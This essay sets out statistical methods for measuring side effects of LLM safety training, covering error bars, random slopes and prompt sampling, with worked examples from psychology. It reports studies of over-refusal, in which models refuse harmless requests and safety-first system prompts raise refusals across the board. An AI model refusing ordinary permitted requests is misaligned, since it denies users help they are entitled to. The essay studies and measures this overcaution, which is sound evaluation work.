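| 20 | 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 51% | 85% |

*Results from Qiu, for 100 problems in each test.*

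Clustering corrects most of the problem with 20 templates, but with 10 the interval still misses the true score three times as often as it should. Clustering failed every time with programming tasks from a single project, because one project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu recommends estimating $\rho$ from earlier results or a pilot study, then widening the ordinary interval by multiplying its width by the square root of the design effect. For single-answer accuracy, the widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time. The pilot needs at least 15 different requests, or its estimate of $\rho$ will be unreliable.

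To estimate an average effect, it is usually best to use many requests with one wording each. A team that also wants to know whether phrasing matters can reword a random subset of the requests.

### When a test finds no refusals

The usual error-bar formula fails when every answer is scored the same. If a model refuses none of 30 harmless prompts, the formula gives a refusal rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, as if the team had proved that refusals never happen.

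A better limit comes from asking how high the true rate could be. If the model refuses a share $p$ of the population, the chance that 30 randomly drawn prompts produce no refusal is $(1-p)^{30}$. At a true rate of 10%, that is about 4%, so such a result would be unlucky but not astonishing. Setting the chance to 5% for $m$ prompts gives the *rule of three*:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that nobody in a drug trial experienced. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases doesn't establish that a drug is harmless. The rule gives only an upper limit, so a team that finds no refusals in 30 prompts shouldn't report a rate of 10% either. Bowyer and colleagues favour the Wilson interval, which is slightly more cautious here and runs from 0% to about 11%.

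A score of zero often leaves a wider range of possible true rates than readers might expect. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, it is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2% on similar prompts. Each type of misreading has only 25 prompts, so the limit for any one type is about 12%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a team would need a score of zero on 3,000 prompts.

In November 2026, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested how system prompts change refusals in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. System prompts that put safety first mostly made models refuse more of everything and did little to help them tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Ten open models answered 850 requests, but because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest.

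All the models shared 28 requests, 20 harmless and 8 harmful. A model that refused none of the 20 harmless requests could still have a true over-refusal rate of about 14% on such requests, and a single harmful request changes the rate for harmful requests by 12.5 points. The study used 73 set-ups, 72 with different instructions and one with none, which makes 1,460 combinations with the harmless requests. That is plenty for comparing instructions on those requests, but it still covers only 20 requests. The main finding also holds for the ten models tested on 850 requests, so it doesn't depend on the small samples, but a ranking of the three leading models would.

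Using 1,460 in the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.2%, which would be far too low if refusals depend on the request. Suppose a model always refuses a particular tenth of harmless requests and never refuses the rest. A team that happens to draw 20 requests from the rest will see no refusals, however many times it repeats them.

Repeated answers help reveal failures that happen only occasionally on a given prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for harmful replies that are absent from a model's first five answers to a prompt but appear in the next twenty. If a prompt triggers such a reply 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that none of the first five answers will be harmful, and a 64% chance that at least one of the next twenty will be.

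A team that only wants to know whether a failure ever occurs should use new prompts, if it has them, rather than repeating old ones. For the same number of answers, randomly drawn new prompts are at least as likely to reveal a failure. Repeats are better when specific prompts matter, as with a hospital's forty emergency questions, where even an occasional refusal could do serious harm.

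## Testing an effect that differs from prompt to prompt: the mind-attribution studies

In 2026 Junsol Kim, Winnie Street and colleagues, at Google and several universities, published two papers on a side effect of safety training. They asked language models each question 100 times, but had only three to five questions on most topics. Their results are therefore very precise for those questions, but it is harder to tell what they imply about others.

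*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, from March, and *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, from July, cover the same three small models: Llama-3-8B from Meta, and Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B from Google. The researchers compared each model with a copy whose refusal behaviour they had switched off. This copy is only a stand-in for a model without safety training, because safety training may change a model in ways that switching off refusals doesn't undo.

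Most of the questions came from a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how readily people see minds in other things. The models rated, from 0 to 10, how much an animal, a machine or a part of nature has a given mental trait. The researchers added questions about chatbots, about humans and about the model itself. They compared the models' answers with those of 500 US residents in a 2023 online survey, which left out the questions about humans.

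| Subject | Questions | Refusals on | Refusals off | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 5 | 2.17 | 4.77 | – |
| Chatbots | 3 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 5 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Nature | 5 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 5 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 3 | 7.00 | 7.57 | – |

*Average ratings from the July paper, over all three models.*

Every rise was statistically significant except the one for humans (p = .30, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 30% of the time). Kim's team concluded that safety training makes models attribute less mind to themselves, animals and nature, but doesn't change how much they attribute to humans or harm their ability to reason about minds.

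The averages in the table hide large differences between the models. The average rating for technology, 1.88, is close to people's 1.86, but Llama's average was 4.84 and the two Gemma models' were 0.82 and 0.01. For animals, Llama's average with refusals on was 6.23, almost exactly the same as people's, so the shortfall comes entirely from the Gemma models, which averaged about 3.

### Five animals and five traits

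The questionnaire has five questions about animals: whether the average fish has free will, whether cows have intentions, whether a cheetah experiences emotions, whether the average insect has a mind of its own, and whether the average reptile has consciousness. Each animal is paired with a different trait, so the questionnaire covers only five of the 25 possible combinations. If the cheetah's rating rose the most, nobody could tell whether this was because of cheetahs or because of emotions.

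A claim about "animals" presumably also covers dogs, cats, pigs and chimpanzees, but none of these is on the questionnaire's list. People probably ask chatbots about their dogs more often than about reptiles. The questionnaire is still a sensible choice for comparing models with people, and it covers the same five traits for animals, technology and nature.

For humans, it covers only three traits: having a mind of one's own, intentions and emotions. If switching off refusals mainly affected ratings of consciousness and free will, humans would look like an exception only because nobody asked about those traits in humans. This resembles Clark's comparison of nouns with verbs, here with five items on one list and three on the other.

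Three questions also leave a lot of uncertainty. The July paper estimates the rise for humans at 0.49 (slightly different from the gap between the averages above), with a 95% interval from −0.53 to 1.50. It estimates the rise for animals at 1.55, with an interval from 0.78 to 2.33. A true rise of 1.2 would fit both results, so finding a significant rise only for animals doesn't show that the two rises differ.

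The March paper did test the difference directly. Ratings of humans rose by 1.33 points less than the other ratings, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance by the paper's calculation. But that test pools animals with chatbots, technology and nature. Comparing only animals with humans, model by model, gives less consistent results.

| Model | Animals, March | Humans, March | Animals, July | Humans, July |
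|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.92 | 0.55 | 2.97 | 1.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.07 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.05 |

*Rise in the average rating with refusals off. The March figures are for models that reasoned before answering.*

Gemma-2-2B's results fit the claim both times. In July, Llama's ratings of animals and humans rose by almost the same amount, and in March, Gemma-2-9B's ratings rose more for humans than for animals.

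Some of the other conclusions rest on even fewer questions. The researchers measured belief in God with a single multiple-choice question, which they converted in March to a scale from 0 to 10. With refusals off, the average rose by 2.94 points when the models reasoned before answering, but by only 0.43 when they answered directly. For Gemma-2-2B, the rise was 6 points in one format and zero in the other. Both average increases are statistically significant, so a team that had used only one format would have been confident in its result, even though the two results differ by a factor of about seven.

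The July study also used 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US attitudes. It found that the models' answers became more like people's in five areas. One of these areas, "values", consists of four questions about making sacrifices for a loved one and one about a relative marrying someone of another religion. The answers are evidence of attitudes to love and marriage, but they show little about moral values in general.

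### Whether reasoning about minds survives

To check whether models could still reason about minds, the researchers used three tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know, want or believe. In MoToMQA, models judge true-or-false statements about characters in short stories, such as one about whether Arthur wanted to help Marta. In HI-ToM, they work out where characters think an object is after others have moved it, sometimes secretly. In SimpleToM, they predict what someone will do when that person lacks a crucial fact, such as that a can of soup contains broken glass. The researchers also used 300 MMLU questions and 70 factual questions about the MoToMQA stories.

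| Test | Questions | Change in March | Change in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, minds | 70 | +2.4 (−5.0 to 9.7) | −1.4 (−6.0 to 3.2) |
| HI-ToM | 200 | −4.2 (−9.1 to 0.8) | +0.2 (−1.8 to 2.1) |
| SimpleToM | 400 | +0.8 (−2.4 to 3.9) | not used |
| MMLU | 300 | +2.1 (−1.1 to 5.4) | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.7) |
| MoToMQA, facts | 70 | +3.8 (−3.6 to 11.2) | +1.4 (−2.4 to 5.3) |

*Change in accuracy, in percentage points, with refusals off, and 95% intervals. The March intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.*

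A positive change would mean that the safety mechanisms had been lowering the model's accuracy. None of the changes is significant, but the March result on MoToMQA is compatible with a loss of almost 10 points. The July intervals are narrower and rule out a loss of more than about 3 points on either test of theory of mind, at least for questions like these. Even these intervals may be slightly too narrow, because some MoToMQA questions share a story and the analysis treats them as unrelated.

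The way the researchers switched off refusals also made a change less likely. They looked for a pattern in each model's internal state that goes with refusing, and accepted only patterns whose removal barely altered the model's output on 32 harmless instructions. This check is a good way to avoid damaging the model, but safety training doesn't have to pass it, so the comparison could miss general harm that training had done.

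The ratings that changed most were about non-human things, while the published examples from the reasoning tests are all about people. The effect of safety training might therefore depend on whether the subject is human, rather than on whether the task is to attribute a mind or to reason about one. Reasoning tests about what a dog wants or a crow knows would help to distinguish these explanations.

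The July study's second intervention added a pattern to the models' internal state that made them more likely to say they were conscious. This roughly doubled the rises in mind ratings. The abstract says that the shifts occurred without impairing theory of mind, but accuracy on HI-ToM fell by 6.8 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 10.1. MMLU accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, but the researchers had chosen the intervention's strength partly to keep that loss within 4 points.

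### How the papers analysed the answers

For each subject, both papers fitted this equation:

$$Y_{imq} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Off}_{imq} + \gamma_m + \delta_q + \varepsilon_{imq}$$

$Y_{imq}$ is answer $i$ from model $m$ to question $q$. $\text{Off}$ is 1 if refusals were off and 0 if they were on, so $\beta$ is the average shift in ratings when refusals are switched off. The term $\gamma_m$ accounts for each model's typical rating, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The term $\delta_q$ accounts for each question's typical rating, including any tendency for models to attribute emotions to cheetahs more readily than free will to fish. But the equation has only one $\beta$, so it assumes that switching off refusals shifts every rating by the same amount.

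The researchers partly corrected for this by clustering their standard errors by model and question, which many studies of language models don't do. All the answers that one model gave to one question count as a group, so the five animal questions and three models make 15 groups. The estimated uncertainty then depends on how much the shift varies across those 15 groups.

An invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose that switching off refusals raises one model's ratings on five questions by 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 2.3 and 3.0 points, an average of 1.62. The model answers each question 100 times in each version, which gives 500 answers per version, and the answers have a standard deviation of 2. If all the answers counted as independent, the 95% interval would be

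$$1.62 \pm 1.96 \times 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{500}} \approx 1.62 \pm 0.25$$

The five shifts have a standard deviation of about 1.05, so an interval calculated across questions is

$$1.62 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{1.05}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 1.62 \pm 1.30$$

or about 0.3 to 2.9. (The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five shifts give only a rough idea of how much shifts vary.) The first interval is right for the average over these five questions. The second is for questions of this kind in general, and it is five times as wide.

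Suppose that two more models answer the same five questions and show exactly the same shifts. Clustering by model and question gives 15 groups and an interval of about 1.62 ± 0.54. That is better than ± 0.25, but still less than half as wide as a claim about other questions requires. The extra models answer no new questions, so they add no information about how questions differ.

The calculation goes wrong because it treats the 15 groups as independent, although the question about fish appears in three of them. A shift can be split into parts:

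$$d_{mq} = \beta + s_q + t_m + r_{mq}$$

Here $s_q$ is particular to the question, $t_m$ to the model, and $r_{mq}$ to that pairing. With five questions and three models, the variance of the average shift is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{5} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{3} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{15}$$

Clustering by model and question in effect divides all three parts by about 15, which is right only for the last. If the conclusion is only about these three models, a simple remedy is to average each question's shift over the models and calculate the interval from the five averages.

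### Why random intercepts don't help

As a check, the March paper repeated its analysis with a random intercept for each question. A model with both a random intercept and a random slope would look like this, leaving out the differences between language models for simplicity:

$$Y_{iq} = \beta_0 + u_q + (\beta_1 + s_q)X_{iq} + \varepsilon_{iq}$$

$X$ is 1 with refusals off and 0 with them on. The random intercept for question $q$ is $u_q$, and its random slope is $s_q$. Subtracting one version's average rating from the other's gives

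$$d_q = \beta_1 + s_q + (\bar\varepsilon_{q1} - \bar\varepsilon_{q0})$$

The intercept has cancelled out, so only $s_q$ can explain why the shift is 0.4 on one question and 3.0 on another. The variance of $s_q$ is the part of the variance formula for choosing how many prompts to use that extra answers don't reduce. An analysis without $s_q$ treats the uneven shifts as random noise in single answers. Such noise averages out over hundreds of answers, so the result looks very precise.

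The March figures show this happening.

| Subject | Average rise | Standard error, clustered | Standard error, random intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.07 | 0.286 | 0.063 |
| Chatbots | 2.28 | 0.300 | 0.074 |
| Technology | 2.13 | 0.319 | 0.058 |
| Nature | 2.32 | 0.385 | 0.062 |
| Animals | 1.63 | 0.262 | 0.055 |
| Humans | 0.74 | 0.319 | 0.103 |

*Results from the March paper, for models that reasoned before answering.*

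The two analyses agree on the size of each rise, as the paper points out, but the random-intercept standard errors are three to six times smaller. The one for animals, 0.055, is what one would expect from about 3,000 independent answers with a standard deviation of 1.5. The rise for humans goes from borderline significant (p = .050) to highly significant (p < .001 after correction for multiple tests). The random-intercept analysis would have produced small standard errors however much the shifts varied between questions, so it isn't good evidence for or against the claim that the models' view of humans stayed intact. Taken at face value, it would undermine that claim.

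The real shifts may vary less than the invented ones. The March paper reports a clustered standard error for each model, and multiplying it by $\sqrt{5}$ gives the standard deviation of that model's five animal shifts. When the models reasoned first, the standard deviation was 0.14 for Llama, 0.36 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.45 for Gemma-2-2B. When they answered directly, it was 0.44, 0.66 and 1.5 respectively.

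These figures are enough to calculate a worst case for the animal questions, in which all the variation within each model comes from questions that behave the same way in every model. The interval across questions for the average of these three models would then be about 1.2 to 2.1 with reasoning and about 0.4 to 2.8 without. Both intervals are above zero, so the rise for animals probably isn't due to five unusual questions, although the five were not a random sample.

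The average shift varies more between the three models than between the questions. With reasoning, the models' averages were 0.88, 2.92 and 1.07. Because these differ so much, they are little help in predicting how large the effect would be in a fourth model.

The July paper also reports the shift on every question in one of its tests. The models rated their belief in 13 things, most of them supernatural, from 0 to 3. With refusals off, belief rose by 0.73 points for witches and 0.70 for vampires, but by only 0.15 for reiki and 0.10 for the Loch Ness monster. The average rise was 0.43. One table gives an interval of 0.41 to 0.45, which treats 3,900 answers as independent. The interval is 0.31 to 0.55 when calculated across the 13 questions, more than five times as wide. Another table in the paper uses clustered errors, and its interval for the same battery is also wide. But all 13 shifts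 are positive, and even the wider interval is far from zero.

### A history of the right test

Clark's paper of 1973 offered a remedy as well as a criticism. Psychologists at the time mostly used *F tests*, which compare the difference between conditions with the variation that chance would produce. The usual version, $F_1$, treats people as a sample and ignores the fact that the experimenter could have used other words. Another version, $F_2$, treats words as a sample and ignores differences between people. Clark proposed a test that allows for both, along with a simpler approximation:

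$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

For example, if $F_1$ is 8 and $F_2$ is 6, both are well above the usual threshold of about 4.3 for an experiment with 24 people and 24 words. But $\min F'$ is only 3.4, so the evidence that the effect extends to new people and new words at the same time is weaker than either test suggests.

According to Barr and colleagues, a leading journal in the field expected authors to report $\min F'$ for a time, but never required it to be significant. Researchers instead required $F_1$ and $F_2$ to be significant separately. Forster and Dickinson had already found in 1976 that this practice doesn't keep false alarms at the intended rate. They also found that $\min F'$ is too cautious when the words differ little or people respond to the treatment similarly, which gave researchers a defensible reason to avoid it.

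Mixed-effects models offered a solution because they can treat both people and materials as random in a single analysis. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) helped popularize them in the study of language. They argued that there are so many possible words and sentences that test materials usually have to be a sample.

Researchers who adopted mixed-effects models often made a new mistake by leaving out random slopes that their designs called for. Barr and colleagues examined 20 later articles that had used these models, and only three had included all of the slopes needed. Six had used only random intercepts, and six gave no information about their random effects.

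Barr's team then simulated experiments in which the treatment had no average effect, so every significant result was a false alarm. Each experiment had 24 people and either 12 or 24 items. In one design, every item appeared in both conditions, just as researchers give the same probe prompt to a model with and without a safety intervention.

| Analysis | False alarms with 12 items | False alarms with 24 items |
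|---|---|---|
| Random intercepts only | 44% | 50% |
| $F_1$ alone | 18% | 14% |
| $F_1$ and $F_2$ both significant | 6% | 7% |
| Random intercepts and slopes | 6% | 6% |
| $\min F'$ | 3% | 3% |

*Results from Barr and colleagues. The intended rate is 5%.*

An analysis with only random intercepts gave false alarms about half the time. It did worse than $F_1$, which ignores items but allows the effect to vary between people, and using more items made it even worse. Adding random slopes brought the false-alarm rate close to the intended level, and the analysis detected real effects more often than $\min F'$ did. These figures depend on the simulation, in which effects varied a lot between people and between items. If a treatment had the same effect on every person and item, random intercepts would be enough.

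Other fields, including social psychology, came to the problem later. Social psychologists often show people photographs of a few individuals and draw conclusions about a whole social group. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) demonstrated the resulting bias and reanalysed several well-known data sets with mixed-effects models. One data set came from the 2011 experiments in which Daryl Bem claimed to find evidence that people can sense the future.

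Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalysed brain scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three simple shapes. They expressed each difference as a z-score, the estimate divided by its uncertainty, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance. In the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, the z-score for faces against shapes fell from 26 to 2.8 when the analysis allowed individual pictures to have different effects. The z-score for angry against fearful faces fell from 3.3 to 0.7.

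They then divided the whole brain into 100 regions and used a stricter threshold of 3. The number of regions that responded differently to faces and shapes fell from 59 to 2, and the number that responded differently to angry and fearful faces fell from 27 to 0.

Some of the original effects may be real despite these drops. One region that lost significance is known for responding to faces and had the highest z-score in the original analysis, 31. Its response varies so much from face to face that 20 faces and three shapes were too few to establish a general difference between the two.

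The average z-score fell much less when a task used more items. In another task from the same project, the experimenters chose arithmetic problems from a pool of more than 7,000, and the score fell by only 4%. It fell by 45% in a condition where almost everyone heard the same six stories.

The brain-imaging study needed a different random effect from the one missing in the mind-attribution papers. Each face was either angry or fearful, so a face that provokes a strong response in everyone makes its category look stronger. A random intercept for each face corrects for this by accounting for the face's overall response. When both versions of a language model answer the same question, the question's overall rating cancels out of the comparison. The analysis instead needs a random slope, which lets the difference between versions vary from question to question. An analyst therefore can't copy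 a formula from one kind of study to the other.

Researchers still often skip this step. *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies*, a study of brain scans made while people watched films, notes that such studies have mostly treated the films as fixed. When the researchers treated film as a random effect, they found consistent results in only a few brain regions. They had eight films, too few to estimate well how much films differ.

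Five animal questions are even fewer, so adding a random slope to the mind-attribution analysis would give only a rough estimate of how much the shifts vary from question to question. Some statisticians also object to treating hand-picked questions as a random sample.

### What the two papers still support

The evidence is strong that switching off refusals makes these three models rate non-human minds more highly. In July, all three models' average ratings rose for every non-human subject and for each of the five traits they rated in themselves. Belief in each of the 13 items of the supernatural battery also rose. A few odd questions could distort the size of the effect, but they would be unlikely to push so many results in the same direction.

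The rise for animals was similar in both papers, at 1.63 points in March and 1.55 in July. But the July study used the same models and the same five questions, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with different models or questions.

Some evidence also comes from inside the models and doesn't depend on switching off refusals. The researchers compared Llama as Meta released it with an earlier version that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They looked for one pattern in the model's internal state that goes with refusing and another that goes with attributing minds to non-human things. The average angle between the two patterns was 100 degrees before training and 110 degrees after, which means they became more opposed. When the researchers replaced the mental traits with physical ones, such as a robot's durability, the change disappeared.

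This makes it more plausible that training caused the effect, though the training taught Llama many things besides safety. It is weaker evidence about other questions, because the researchers built the pattern for attributing minds from the same questionnaire. When they tested the change, they also treated 32 layers of one model as separate pieces of evidence, although neighbouring layers are usually similar.

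The claim that humans are an exception is much less secure. It rests on three questions that leave out consciousness and free will, and it doesn't hold consistently across the three models. The claim that models keep their ability to reason about minds is fairly well supported for these models on stories about people. But the July paper mentions that all the models the team studied at the start of the project lost some of this ability when claims of consciousness were suppressed, and that this changed with newer releases. So the result may depend on which models a team tests.

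A follow-up could settle much of this without generating more answers. The researchers collected 500 answers about animals from each version of each model by asking each of five questions 100 times. They could instead ask about all five traits in each of 20 animals, including dogs and chimpanzees, and collect five answers to each of those 100 questions. Asking about the same traits in different kinds of people, such as infants, strangers and surgeons, would make the comparison between animals and humans fair.

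## What to do when prompts were never drawn at random

A random effect treats the tested prompts as a random sample from a larger population, but they usually aren't one. Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's prompts by hand, and language models wrote OR-Bench's. Statistical software will still calculate an interval for such a set. Critics of random effects object that this interval may not describe anything real, because it measures how much results would vary between random samples when no random sample was taken.

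In a hypothetical study of refusal training, a team writes 40 harmless prompts, eight on each of five sensitive subjects, and runs each one enough times that random variation in the answers hardly matters. After training, the refusal rate rises by 40 percentage points on computer security and by 3 to 7 points on medicines, household chemicals, violent history and crime fiction, for an average of 12. Within each subject, the increase varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 5 points.

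The 95% interval around that average depends on what the team pretends to have sampled.

| What the team treats as a random draw | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Eight prompts from each of five fixed subjects | 12 ± 1.6 |
| 40 prompts from one large pool | 12 ± 4.8 |
| Five subjects from a long list of sensitive subjects | 12 ± 20 |

Each calculation would be right for a team that had drawn its prompts in that way. This team wrote down what came to mind.

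### Fifty years of disagreement

Psychologists began arguing about this soon after Clark's 1973 paper. Wike and Church published critical comments in 1976, objecting among other things that researchers seldom choose their test words at random. The same journal published a *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* the same year.

Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) later made a more technical criticism in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*. They argued that $F_1$, the ordinary test that treats only people as a sample, is correct in many experiments. It is correct when researchers have controlled the differences between items by matching the items in the two conditions or by counterbalancing, which means using every item in both.

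The choice of statistical test can decide whether there is a finding. Schuurman (2011), in a set of seminar slides, describes an experiment in which people read some sentences and later judged whether 48 sentences were grammatical. Some of the 48 exactly repeated an earlier sentence, and others only shared its structure. The difference between these two kinds was significant by $F_1$, borderline by its counterpart for items, $F_2$, and far from significant by Clark's $\min F'$, which combines the two (p = .195).

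Most side-effect studies are counterbalanced in this sense, because both versions of the model answer every prompt. But when Barr and colleagues simulated such a design, $F_1$ alone still gave too many false alarms if effects varied between items. Raaijmakers (2003), in *A Further Look at "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, discusses the related case where only some items in a counterbalanced experiment show the effect. Over-refusal often follows this pattern, with large changes on a few topics and almost none on the rest.

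The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* only partly accepts the argument for counterbalancing, because a design that restricts the materials also restricts what the result can generalize to, however well it balances them. It recommends giving each participant a different random selection of items, if the pool is large enough, so that differences between items show up as differences between participants. For a language model, the equivalent is to draw a new prompt for every answer.

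In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extended Clark's complaint to most of psychology. He argued that researchers treat people as a random effect but rarely do the same for the materials, tasks or laboratories they also want to generalize over, so their broad verbal conclusions have little connection to the numbers meant to support them.

Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, replied that Yarkoni's proposal can't work for the abstract concepts psychologists study. A question about a cheetah's emotions is one way to measure how readily a model attributes minds to animals, but nobody can define the full set of ways, so there is no population to sample from. The concept is also more than the sum of its measurements.

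Another commentary, "Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability", objected that materials often differ systematically, and that a random effect wrongly treats those differences as chance. The 40-point rise on computer security in the invented study probably has a cause, and a developer would do better to find that cause than to widen the error bars to cover the rise. Gigerenzer's view was closer to Yarkoni's. He blamed unthinking routine for the habit of sampling people but not materials.

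The objection by Lakens and colleagues is stronger for some side effects than for others. A company could in principle list every harmless request that its users sent last year, so a claim about those requests has a population, even if a team didn't draw its prompts from it. The objection is stronger for a claim about questions on animal minds, because nobody could list every possible one.

A team that doesn't treat its prompts as a sample from a population needs other support for a claim about animals in general, such as a tested explanation of why the effect occurs or a repeat of the test with different questions.

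Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, point out that no statistical rule requires random sampling before researchers can treat materials as a random factor. The analysis tests whether an effect is large relative to the variation among the materials, much as if the researchers had repeated the experiment with each one. Psychologists rarely draw their participants at random either, yet few conclude that they should ignore the differences between people.

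Reporting a confidence interval for hand-picked prompts is reasonable if readers understand its limits. It gives a rough idea of how much the average result would change if the same people wrote another set in the same way. Their habits, such as a fondness for questions about hacking, would carry over to the new set, so the interval doesn't cover the errors those habits cause. The interval can also be too wide, because writers who look for variety may produce prompts that differ more than real requests do.

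### One witness for each age group

So far the dispute has been about how widely a result applies. Wells and Windschitl had the more basic worry that an experiment with too few materials may not have tested the intended category at all.

Their best example is research on whether jurors believe children. Researchers filmed a child or an adult reading the same testimony and asked people to rate how credible the witness was. Some studies found children less credible than adults, some found them more credible, and others found no difference. Most of the studies used only one child and one adult.

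In 1989 Wells and two colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults as witnesses, and had seven people rate each one's credibility. Witnesses of the same age differed from one another far more than the age groups did. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier studies had compared only one child with one adult. Wells and Windschitl describe such an experiment as having a sample size of one, however many people rate the witnesses.

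Using two witnesses from each group is only slightly better. If age makes no difference, there is still a one in three chance that both children will be more credible than both adults, or the reverse. With enough jurors, that difference will also be statistically significant.

The result can even point the wrong way when there is a real difference. In one illustration, adults are more credible than children on average, but about half the range of scores overlaps. An experimenter who picks one witness at random from each group will pick a child who is more credible than the adult 10.7% of the time. Recruiting more jurors makes that wrong result more likely to be statistically significant.

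The problem is easy to miss. The two researchers sent psychologists and students a description of an invented study in which a man and a woman asked 1,020 people for directions. People helped the man 88% of the time and the woman 57% of the time, and the stated conclusion was that gender matters. Fewer than 15% of the psychology faculty noticed that the study had used only one man and one woman when the description called them a "male accomplice" and a "female accomplice", compared with 63% when it called them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore.

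This criticism only partly applies to side-effect studies. Wells and Windschitl exempt experiments that use the same material in every condition, because the material's peculiarities can't be mistaken for the effect of the treatment. When both versions of a model answer the same prompts, the average change on those prompts is due to the intervention.

Comparisons between kinds of prompt, such as the one Kim's team made between animal and human minds, are not protected from oddities in individual questions. These oddities may not affect both versions of the model equally. Wells and Windschitl make this point about their own field, where a treatment can have an unusual effect on an unusual item.

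They don't think every study needs a large sample. Researchers can sometimes match their materials on the features most likely to matter, or give evidence that an item is typical of its category. They can also vary the category directly, for example by telling participants that an unseen person is male or female. This is simple with a language model, since a researcher can change only the subject of a question, asking whether a cow has intentions and then whether a nurse does.

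### Choosing prompts to isolate a cause

Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that psychologists should first make sure their chosen materials have an effect for the reason they propose. For at least 60 years, in his view, they have wrongly focused on whether that effect resembles the effect of the materials they didn't choose. In many studies, five to ten well-chosen items can be enough to test the proposed reason, if researchers check whether the results agree.

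He developed two tools for this with Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025). *Mix-and-Match* is a procedure for dividing the possible materials into kinds and choosing some from each, which is called stratified sampling. It is meant to be systematic enough for another team to repeat and comes with a form on which researchers disclose how they made their choices. The *stimulus plot* shows the result for every item.

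A stimulus plot has two panels. The first shows the average for each item in both conditions, and the second shows the difference between them, sorted from smallest to largest. The second panel also has a line for the differences that chance would produce if the true effect were the same for every item. This line slopes upwards because the differences are sorted and chance makes some larger than others, just as five people who each toss a fair coin 20 times will usually get different numbers of heads.

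The three researchers applied the plot to a 2022 study about revealing other people's secrets. Participants had read stories about a secret wrong and judged whether it was acceptable to reveal it. Each story had two versions, one in which the wrong was intentional and one in which it was unintentional. The averages over 20 pairs of stories were 2.55 and 3.20, a highly significant difference, but only 11 of the pairs showed a significant effect individually.

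The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either deliberately to cope with emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suggests that participants may have wanted to get him help rather than punish a wrong. The story at the other end of the range was about a woman who hadn't told her husband about some opera tickets, either to surprise him or because she forgot. Its effect went the other way, perhaps because planning a surprise isn't wrong.

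These explanations are guesses, as Simonsohn says, and the most extreme of 20 results are probably partly due to luck. Testing the explanations would require new stories. Nine pairs showed no significant effect, but each pair is a small experiment, so this doesn't show that their effects are zero. Still, the average did not reveal that some of the stories might be measuring something else.

In the second example, the average hid the effects almost completely. In a 2023 study, 105 students were shown sets of four photographs and chose a partner for a task from each. The study concluded that an expansive pose, with the body spread out, didn't influence willingness to interact with Black partners. Students chose them 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. But the pose made a significant difference for about half of the individual Black partners, making students choose some more often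 and others less often. Students chose one man 47% of the time in a closed pose and 13% of the time in an expansive one.

Ignoring direction, the average difference was 12.7 points for Black partners and 11.0 for White ones. Some of this is noise, because chance differences can't cancel out when their signs are ignored. If about half the students saw each person in each pose, chance alone would produce an average difference of 6 or 7 points. But chance wouldn't make half of the individual results significant, so the effects in opposite directions are probably real. Their cause is unknown, because the published paper doesn't include the photographs and the researchers didn't share them when asked.

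An average side effect of zero can hide opposite changes in the same way. A random slope would widen the interval around that zero without showing which prompts' results had changed, or why. Simonsohn likewise distinguishes accounting for variation from exploring it.

His advice about the number of prompts is harder to apply to side effects. Ten prompts may be enough to test an explanation, but they will rarely give a useful average over users' requests, which a developer needs in order to know how many more refusals users will meet. For that, the older advice to use dozens or hundreds of materials is still right.

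### One study designed in two ways

Suppose a developer suspects that refusal training has made a model refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words. The developer would run a different study under each of the two approaches.

| | To estimate how often it happens | To find out why it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Several hundred harmless requests drawn from usage records | About ten requests on varied subjects, each in an alarming and a plain wording |
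| Analysis | Average change in refusals, with an interval calculated across requests | Change for each wording of each request, plotted beside what chance would produce |
| Conclusion | "Needless refusals rose by 0.3 points on requests like those our users send" | "The training made refusals depend more on alarming words" |

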